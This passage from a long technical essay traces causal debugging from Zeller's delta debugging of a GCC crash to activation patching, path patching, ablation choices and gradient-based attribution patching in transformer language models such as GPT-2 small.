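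Three more stops in that interval narrowed it to seven lines of `combine.c`, which executed only in the failing run. Those lines rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c, but both products pointed to the same c in memory, which led to the cycle. GCC 2.95.3 fixed the bug by making a separate copy of c.

Producing the chain took around two hours on a 500 MHz PC. Extracting the compiler's state through gdb took up most of that time, at 15 to 20 minutes per extraction.

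### Why it worked, and Zeller's limits

Zeller was surprised by how often a program could keep running after HOWCOME had set its variables to more or less meaningless values. One reason is that the copied values came from a real run, so they were at least consistent with each other. When a program's state makes no sense, the program tends to break visibly, and the algorithm discards that test as unresolved. A neural network always outputs logits, so it doesn't fail visibly in this way. In a well-organised program, only a few variables control any particular behaviour. On four other programs, HOWCOME always narrowed the differences to one, in at most 42 tests.

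Zeller also listed several limits. The method needs an alternate run that works, and it can only identify variables that exist in both runs and have different values. It can also miss differences in state outside the program, for example when both runs use the same number for an open file but the number refers to different files.

Delta debugging returns only one cause, even if there are several. Removing `+ 1.0` is one of the edits that would have stopped GCC from crashing, and another edit would have led to a different chain. The algorithm cannot determine which cause is most useful to a programmer.

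A cause is also not necessarily an error. The PLUS node was a cause of the crash, but GCC was right to build it. Zeller compares such a variable to an accomplice, and the programmer still has to find the error.

Finally, narrowing may fail when a large part of the state affects the outcome, as in Zeller's examples of numerical and cryptographic programs. The algorithm can then run many tests without reducing the difference any further. A neural network is also a numerical program, so a few activations may not account for a given behaviour.

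### Finding when the cause changes

HOWCOME's three stopping points sampled only a few of the thousands of states that a run passes through. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) also searched over the course of the run for what they called cause transitions, moments when one variable stops being the cause of the failure and another becomes the cause.

Their example is a small program that sorts its arguments. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7 8 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 11. Inside the sorting function, 12 variables differed between the two runs. Copying six of them into the passing run changed nothing, and the search eventually reached `a[2]`, the third element of the array. Setting it to 0 in the passing run gave 0 8 9, and setting it to 7 in the failing run gave 7 11.

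But the failing run was sorting two numbers, so a third element shouldn't have mattered. The search over time showed why it did. Early in the run, the cause was `argc`, which in C counts the program's name as well as its arguments. From line 35 onwards, the cause was `a[2]`. Line 35 calls `shell_sort(a, argc)` when it should pass `argc - 1`, so the function sorts one element too many.

The algorithm finds transitions by binary search. If the cause is different at two points in the run, the algorithm isolates the cause halfway between them, then repeats this on each half in which the cause changes. With m transitions and n steps, this takes about m log n runs of delta debugging. On GCC, a compiler of 338,000 lines, the search took about 12 hours. The last transition before the crash was one step away from the faulty code.

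Cleve and Zeller also tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs. In 26% of the cases, a programmer who started from the cause transitions would have found the fault after reading at most a tenth of the code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. In nearly half the cases, none of the methods helped much.

### Changing the failing run instead

In *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*, Zhang, Gupta and Gupta worked in the opposite direction, looking for a change that makes a failing run succeed. They reran the failing program many times, reversing the outcome of one branch in each run, until it produced the correct output. The search is much smaller because a branch has only two outcomes, while an integer variable has billions of possible values. The method also needs no passing run to copy values from, but someone must know the correct output.

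The search found a suitable branch for 15 of 20 faults. The number of attempts depended heavily on the order in which it tried the branches. For one fault in the build tool make, it took 155,492 attempts when working backwards from the end of the run, but only 102 when starting with the branches most closely connected to the wrong output. The fault was often not in the branch itself. For example, one faulty version of flex used the wrong index to look up a number, which later sent the program down the wrong branch, and the programmer had to trace the number back to find the mistake.

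The nearest equivalent in a network would be to force the router of a mixture-of-experts model to choose a different expert.

Value replacement is closer to what researchers do with activations. In *Effective and Efficient Localization of Multiple Faults Using Value Replacement*, Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta describe a tool that replaces the values a statement uses in a failing run with values the same statement used in other tests. If the output becomes correct, the statement is suspicious, and the tool ranks statements by the number of failing runs in which this happens. Finding one fault this way took more than 14 hours, which Jeffrey and colleagues later cut to 27 minutes by avoiding repeated work and running tests in parallel.

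Dimitrov and Zhou's tool, described in *Anomaly-Based Bug Prediction, Isolation, and Validation*, learns what is normal from passing runs, such as the range of addresses to which an instruction usually writes. In the failing run, it nullifies abnormal results and checks whether the failure goes away. This is more like the hook that sets an attention head to zero than like Zeller's swap.

### Mixtures that neither run would produce

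Copying only part of a state can create behaviour that occurred in neither of the original runs. Sumner and Zhang (2013), in *Comparative Causality*, call this confounding, and illustrate it with a program like this:

```
if y > 1 and z < 6:
    y = 5
else:
    y = y + 1
print(y)
```

| Run | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Failing | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Passing, with y copied | 2 | 3 | 5 |
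| Passing, with z copied | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Passing, with both copied | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Both original runs take the `else` branch, and the outputs differ only because y differs. But copying y alone makes the program take the other branch and print 5. A search for the smallest set of values that reproduces the 3 therefore reports both y and z, although z made no difference to the original outputs. Zeller's two-sided search would report only y, but it would reach that result by first copying z into the passing run.

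Copying in only one direction can also miss a cause. Sumner and Zhang's second example ends with these lines:

```
if x > y:
    x = 3
print(x)
```

The passing run reaches these lines with x = 5 and y = 3, and prints 3. The failing run reaches them with x = 1 and y = 6, and prints 1. Copying x = 1 into the passing run makes it print 1, which wrongly suggests that x alone explains the failure. Copying x = 5 into the failing run makes it print 5 rather than 3, because y = 6 still prevents the assignment. The failing run went wrong partly because it skipped that line, and copying values into the passing run doesn't show why.

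Sumner and Zhang address this by testing both directions and restricting the rerun to branches that at least one of the original runs took. In the first example, both runs took the `else` branch, so the mixed run has to take it too, and copying y alone now prints 3. They compared this with the older method on 15 real bugs in programs such as grep and tar. Confounding affected the older method on 11 of them. The older method missed the root cause of 11 bugs, while the new one missed four, and the average time fell from about 14 minutes to under three.

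Testing both directions works just as well for networks. Restricting the branches doesn't help, because a standard transformer has none. Mixing activations from the two runs can still produce combinations of values that neither run contained.

Rößler, Fraser and colleagues (2012) avoid mixed states altogether. In *Isolating Failure Causes through Test Case Generation*, which Zeller co-wrote, they warn that delta debugging on program states easily produces states the program could never reach by itself. Their tool, BugEx, instead generates new inputs similar to the failing one and looks for features that separate failing runs from passing ones. In one bug they studied, a date library failed on 18 October 2009 in Brazilian time. BugEx traced the failure to a branch that runs only near a change to or from daylight saving time.

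BugEx found the important facts for six of seven real bugs, using only runs that could really happen. But a new input usually changes many things at once, so BugEx has to infer causes from correlations across many runs, whereas Zeller's method can change just one variable.

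## Activation patching: copying activations between two network runs

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Zeller's debugger did roughly the same thing to a compiler. Patching takes only a few lines of code with forward hooks, but choosing the prompts and interpreting the result take much longer.

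### The procedure

The usual teaching example is the task of indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Nanda works through this example in *Attribution Patching*.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one detail. The sentence above is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer.
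2. Choose a metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, note the metric and cache the activations.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the metric.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its cached clean value. The later layers compute their results from the replacement.
6. Repeat step 5 for every activation of interest.

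Researchers usually rescale the result so that they can compare prompts:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the metric is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the copied activation closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Scores can fall outside this range. If the patched run gave −2.0, the score would be −0.25, because the patch pushed the model further from "Mary".

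The scores of different activations don't have to add up to 1, because a later vector may contain information that an earlier one supplied, and both then get credit for it.

In TransformerLens, with the two prompts stored as `clean` and `corrupted`, one patch looks like this:

```
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(x, hook):
    x[:, -5] = cache[hook.name][:, -5]
    return x

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
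    corrupted,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", patch)],
)
```

The hook replaces the residual stream entering layer 6 at the fifth token from the end, which is the name of the person giving the bag.

Each patch needs its own forward pass. The prompt has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so covering every layer and position takes 168 patched runs, and covering all 144 heads at every position takes 2,016. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, names the number of runs as the method's main drawback. Gradient-based estimates avoid most of the extra runs but are less accurate.

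### Where the method came from

The technique has several names because researchers came to it with different questions.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find which parts of the model were responsible for this change, they borrowed a method for separating direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may improve a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects.

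In a network, a neuron or attention head plays the role of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues measured its indirect effect with activation patching, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". Researchers can run a network twice, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. On one set of sentences, intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

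*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses interchange interventions to test hypotheses about what an activation represents. For example, a researcher might think that one location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test is stricter than looking for a high patching score, because the researcher has to predict an answer that neither original run gave. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers an extension to quantities that a network spreads over several neurons.

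Activation patching became popular through a version called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" rather than writing a second prompt, then restored one clean activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall the facts.

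### Following a name through GPT-2 small

In the John and Mary example, Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the third name (the "John" or "Mary" who gives the bag), so a patch there fully restores the output of the run it was copied from. After the last layer, only a patch at the final token has an effect, because the model computes its prediction from that position. Patching the words before the giver's name has no effect at any layer, since their activations are identical in both runs.

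The information stays at the giver's name until about layer 7, then moves directly to the final token during layers 7 and 8, without stopping at "gave", "the" or "bag".

Nanda points out that this map shows where the information is, but not what the model has computed from it. The map would be the same if the model had already computed by layer 7 that "John" is a repeated name, or if it first moved "John" to the final token and only there computed which name to avoid.

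Results from a single pair of prompts can also mislead because GPT-2 has a fixed bias toward some names. This bias raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the typical logit difference of 3. Running each pair again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped, then averaging the two results, cancels the bias.

### Path patching and the 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find every attention head involved in the task. Patching a whole head changes everything downstream of it, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through other heads. The paper introduced path patching to separate the two.

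Take two tiny networks in which component A is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

| | B | Output | Clean output | A replaced everywhere | A replaced only on its path to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3A | B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Network 2 | A | 2A + B | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives the same result for both networks. In the last column, B keeps its clean value while the output receives the corrupted A. Only network 2's output changes, because only its output reads A directly.

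In a transformer, the researcher replaces one attention head's output while freezing all the other heads at their original values, and records the resulting input to the receiving component. In another run, the researcher gives the receiving component that input and computes everything after it normally.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. The numbers below give the layer and then the head.

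| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Name Movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend from the final token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Movers (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token and Induction Heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |

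The S-Inhibition Heads run at the final token and read from the second "John". They are in layers 7 and 8, which fits the jump in Nanda's map.

The full circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads, including eight backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are disabled. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

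The circuit did worse on a harder test. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violated this, and found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart.

### What later work revised

Later papers support the main outline. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) looks for learned features instead of heads and finds close counterparts of the Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and Induction Heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different search method and also reports significant but imperfect agreement.

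The circuit explains GPT-2's mistakes much less well. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choices with the full model's on each prompt. With everything outside the circuit set to averages, the two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small rarely fails at this task, so the errors barely affect an average score. Restoring 63 more combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

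One possible explanation for the gap is that wrong answers tend to have small margins, so any small disturbance could flip them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. The gap remained for the indirect-object task but shrank on some science questions with newer models.

The circuit and the full model also perform differently on slightly changed sentences. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, as one would expect if it detects repeated names. But *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit did better than the full model on prompts that repeat the indirect object. In the circuit as described, the Duplicate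 Token Heads receive information only from the second "John", so the extra "Mary" can't affect them. The full model uses all the same heads for these prompts, but with additional connections between them.

Wang and colleagues found the right attention heads for a narrow family of sentences, but their list of connections was less reliable for predicting what those heads do outside that family.

### Which run receives the copy

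The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain why the two can give different results.

Suppose components A and B feed into C, and the model answers correctly only if C is 1. In the clean run A and B are both 1, and in the corrupted run both are 0. Patching A alone gives:

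| | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, still wrong | 0 AND 1 = 0, now wrong |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, now right | 0 OR 1 = 1, still right |

Denoising misses A in the AND circuit, and noising misses it in the OR circuit. Sumner and Zhang found the same problem in programs, where copying values in only one direction could hide a cause. In GPT-2 small, the Name Movers and their backup heads work somewhat like an OR gate, so noising the Name Movers alone makes them look less important than they are.

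Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. An activation can be sufficient in this sense and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of the head and the embeddings.

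*Weight Patching* (2026) tested the heads that activation patching had ranked highest in Llama-3.2-3B. Disabling them made the instruction-tuned model ignore requests to write in capitals or put a title in double angle brackets. Transferring the heads to the base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, didn't make it obey these requests. The heads were necessary for the behaviour but didn't contain the ability. This evidence comes from a few sample outputs, so it is more an illustration of the distinction than a measurement of it.

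### What to put in an activation's place

A researcher who only wants to remove an activation (ablation) doesn't need a carefully matched prompt. The simplest method is to replace the activation with zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead.

Suppose a head outputs 6 when a name repeats and 4 when it doesn't. Zero ablation removes this distinction, but also removes the constant of about 5 that the rest of the model depends on. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes the distinction but keeps the constant. Resampling copies the output from another prompt, so the value is 4 or 6. Arora mentions a drawback of the mean in *The Hittite problem*, which is that it can be a value that never occurs on any real input, as 5 is here.

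The mean also depends on which prompts go into it. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still signal a repeated name. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

These choices can change how faithful a whole circuit appears, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reported. Zhang and colleagues scored Wang's 26 heads by how much of the model's logit difference they preserved. For the same circuit and task, the score was 0.956 when everything else was replaced with averages, 0.906 with constants chosen by an optimiser, and 0.644 with resampled activations. Anyone who reports that a circuit explains 96% of a behaviour therefore has to specify what replaced the rest of the model.

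### How much to copy, and where

A patch can cover the whole residual stream at one position, the output of an attention or MLP layer, one head, one neuron, or one path. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large patches and moving to smaller ones, because large ones take fewer runs to cover the model.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, as Meng and colleagues had done. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may jointly do something that none does alone, in which case the result applies to the whole group rather than the layer at its centre.

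Copying more activations isn't necessarily better. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how models that take in speech use intonation. Patching the position where the model gives its answer shifted the answer consistently in both directions, while patching every position in the same layer was less consistent and could shift the answer the wrong way.

Two studies from August 2026 seem to conflict on which layers matter in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. When a perturbed prompt made the 14-billion-parameter model fail, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* copied in activations from the original prompt, one layer at a time. This repaired 73.1% of the failures for the first third of the layers, 71.1% for the middle third and 42.3% for the last. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* swapped the residual stream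 between two contexts in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had little effect in early layers and a strong effect in late layers.

Both patterns appear in Nanda's map of GPT-2 small. Patches at the giver's name work only in early layers, and patches at the final token work only in late ones. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without the position and the task. The 14-billion-parameter experiment also included a control in which random patches repaired 20.5% of the failures, so some of the apparent repairs evidently don't depend on copying the right information.

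### How to corrupt the prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt can affect the result as much as the choice of patch. When Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the clear peak in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers mostly disappeared. Noise produced peaks two to five times higher than matched prompts did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that have little to do with the fact being tested, though they don't claim that the earlier result was an illusion.

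They found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the Name Movers place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the giver's name makes them attend just as strongly to the other name, but adding noise to the giver's name splits their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads gave a score of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

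Even with matched prompts, the results depend on which words differ. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three Name Movers when they replaced the giver's name and scored patches by logit difference. When they replaced the two names in the first clause, they found all three with almost every method they tried.

### How to score the output

The choice of metric can also hide components. When Zhang and Nanda scored patches by the probability of the correct name, they missed one of the two Negative Name Movers. That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. Logits have no lower limit, so they found both heads when they used the logit difference.

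Measuring effects as probabilities also exaggerates some and shrinks others, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but a probability of 0.2% to only about 1.5%.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but it can be misleading. If a patch damages the model so badly that all tokens get the same logit, the difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0. With the clean and corrupted values from the first example, 3.0 and −1.0, the patch scores (0 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.25, although it gave the model no information about Mary. If the corrupted value were −3.0, the score would be 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether "Mary" went up or "John" only came down.

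Accuracy depends even more on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at 79.7%. The first figure only requires "Mary" to rank above "John", but the second apparently requires it to rank above every other token.

### Compared with swapping program variables

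Activation patching needs nothing like Zeller's matching of memory graphs. Both runs use the same weights, so the residual stream entering layer 6 exists in both, and its 200th number feeds into the same weights in both. A researcher can copy the vector as it stands. (Two networks trained separately don't share coordinates in this way, even if they have the same architecture.)

The two prompts have to line up token by token. If one name is a single token and its replacement is two, every later token shifts by one position, and a patch that copies position by position will put each later token's activation on its neighbour. Zhang and Nanda avoided this by using replacements with the same number of tokens.

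Alignment also matters because activations can encode positions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly pass on where the first "John" was, and only slightly which name it was. They compare this signal to a pointer. It can be copied unchanged, but it still refers to a position in the prompt it came from. If the names in the first clause are in a different order in the two prompts, the copied signal directs the Name Movers away from the name they should copy. When Wang and colleagues deliberately copied such signals, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Copying from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching those heads.

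The two methods also score outcomes differently. Zeller's test returned pass, fail or unresolved, so a variable that contributed only part of a failure could look irrelevant when he copied it alone. Activation patching can measure the small contributions of many heads by using a logit difference, which is a number. Scoring patches by accuracy loses this advantage. But patching has no unresolved outcome to flag an incoherent mixture of activations.

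The methods all need a second run for comparison, and they miss any cause that is the same in both runs. Zeller could trace the GCC crash to an extra addition only because his other input file lacked it. In the John and Mary example, some part of GPT-2 must establish that the next word should be a name. That part does this equally in both runs, so copying its activations changes nothing, and its score of zero doesn't mean that it is unimportant.

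Researchers can get around this by changing what differs. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corrupted versions of the same sentence, including these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The name but not the position, since the answer is still the second name |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name repeats at all |
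| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Anything that depends on the names |

All four are in English, so they can't show how the model represents the prompt's language. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest studying this by pairing a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation.

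## Using gradients to estimate many patches at once

If each patch needs its own forward pass, mapping all the neurons in even a small model can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Ordinary debugging has the same problem, because raising `count` from 3 to 4 might change nothing or send the program down another branch, and the only way to find out is to run it. But a neural network is differentiable, so a tiny change to any activation changes the output by a proportionate amount, and researchers can calculate those proportions for every activation at once.

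### One backward pass

M(a) is the metric as a function of one activation a, with everything else about the run held fixed. The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast M changes with each number in a. A backward pass works from the metric towards the input, computing the gradients at each layer from those at later layers. For example, if M rises by 2 for each unit of a later activation b, and b rises by 3 for each unit of a, then M rises by 6 for each unit of a. One backward pass therefore covers the whole network. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights.

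If a patch adds δ to the activation, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. When δ is small, the terms from H onwards are usually much smaller than the one before them. Nanda proposed leaving them out, and called the result attribution patching:

estimated change in M = (a_source − a) · ∇M(a)

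Both a and the gradient come from the run that receives the patch, and a_source comes from the other run. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) in the receiving run and (3, −1) in the other, and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1). The estimated change is 1 × 0.4 + (−2) × 0.1 = 0.2.

The John and Mary prompt has 15 tokens, including the start marker that TransformerLens adds by default, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses roughly 540 times less compute. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates a reduction of about 30,000-fold. Estimating the effects of patching all 552,960 combinations of neuron and position in GPT-2 small would need the same three passes.

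The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, so a researcher can start with layers and break the interesting ones down into heads without running the model again. Adding estimates doesn't work for heads in different layers, because part of the earlier head's effect may pass through the later one.

### Where the estimate fails

Suppose the metric is sigmoid(10h), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and a patch changes h from 1 to 0. The curve is almost flat at h = 1, so the gradient gives an estimated change of about −0.0005, but the metric actually falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. A patch that changes h from 0 to 1 starts at the steepest point of the curve, where the gradient is 2.5, so the estimate is about five times too large.

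Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in the AtP* paper, found that attention often causes this problem. If only one key changes, the head's attention weight on that key follows a sigmoid curve. A head that already gives one token nearly all its attention is on a flat part of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero, so its queries and keys can seem irrelevant when they aren't.

Kramár and colleagues also describe errors that arise when effects partly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is too large by a ninth, the estimated total is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.

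Large changes are harder to estimate than small ones. On GPT-2 small, Nanda got good estimates for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poor ones for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is that the model rescales the stream before using it. Doubling the stream after the last layer changes almost nothing, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. The estimate therefore predicts almost no effect from shrinking the stream to zero, although doing so would erase everything the model had computed about the prompt.

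### Repairing the estimate

If a component looks important but isn't, an exact patch will reveal the mistake. Components that matter but have estimates near zero are a bigger problem, because nobody is likely to check them. Kramár and colleagues designed an improved method, AtP*, to catch these.

For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, it would calculate the drop of 0.5 directly. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

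To deal with cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the cancellation example, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, while the other passes still give 0. For a model with 12 layers, the result is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

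Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, measured their exact effects by patching them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the most important ones. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP* generally improved on it. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

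Integrated gradients is a more general fix that averages the gradient at several points between the old and new values. For sigmoid(10h), averaging over h = 0.75 and h = 0.25 gives an estimate of −0.35, and ten evenly spaced points give −0.50. Each point needs its own backward pass, and when researchers do this for each head separately, they lose most of the original saving in compute.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead calculate the next Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. Adding this term barely helps in the sigmoid example, because the curve is so flat at h = 1 that the estimate only moves from −0.0005 to −0.0027. They therefore also split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

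To compare the methods, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of their results:

| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
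| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |

Integrated gradients should converge on the true effect given enough points, so it is strange that ten points still leave an error of 40.6% on factual recall. Either the metric changes very abruptly somewhere between the two values, or the estimate and the exact patch differ in some other way.

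Inaccurate estimates can still identify the most important components. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the plain gradient identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. It underrated one head, which ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimate.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to a patch, and argue that AtP* corrects only what happens close to the patched component. AtP* helped most with queries and keys, whereas Zhang and Wang tested the outputs of heads and MLP neurons, so their results are compatible with its success.

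A few exact patches can also help correct the estimates for components that aren't patched exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on any one prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the unchecked estimates. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches for the 14,336 neurons in each layer, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

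### Three ways to search

Gradients reduce the computation needed to estimate the effect of a single patch, but a circuit consists of components that work together. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 edges, each carrying one component's output to another's input.

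ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted run and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

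ACDC's result can depend on the threshold, the metric and the order in which it tests the edges. ACDC also tends to miss components that make the answer worse, such as the Negative Name Movers, because removing them improves the score.

Delta debugging, the algorithm behind Zeller's work on GCC, tests whole groups of differences and splits them when the result is unclear. For the 2,160 combinations of head and position, the three searches compare as follows:

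| Search | Number of tests | What it assumes about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every site separately | 2,160 | Each cause has a visible effect by itself |
| Remove one at a time, as ACDC does with edges | 2,160 | Anything that can go now will not be needed later |
| Split groups, as in delta debugging | 11 to about 4.7 million | Groups give clear passes or failures, and one cause is enough |

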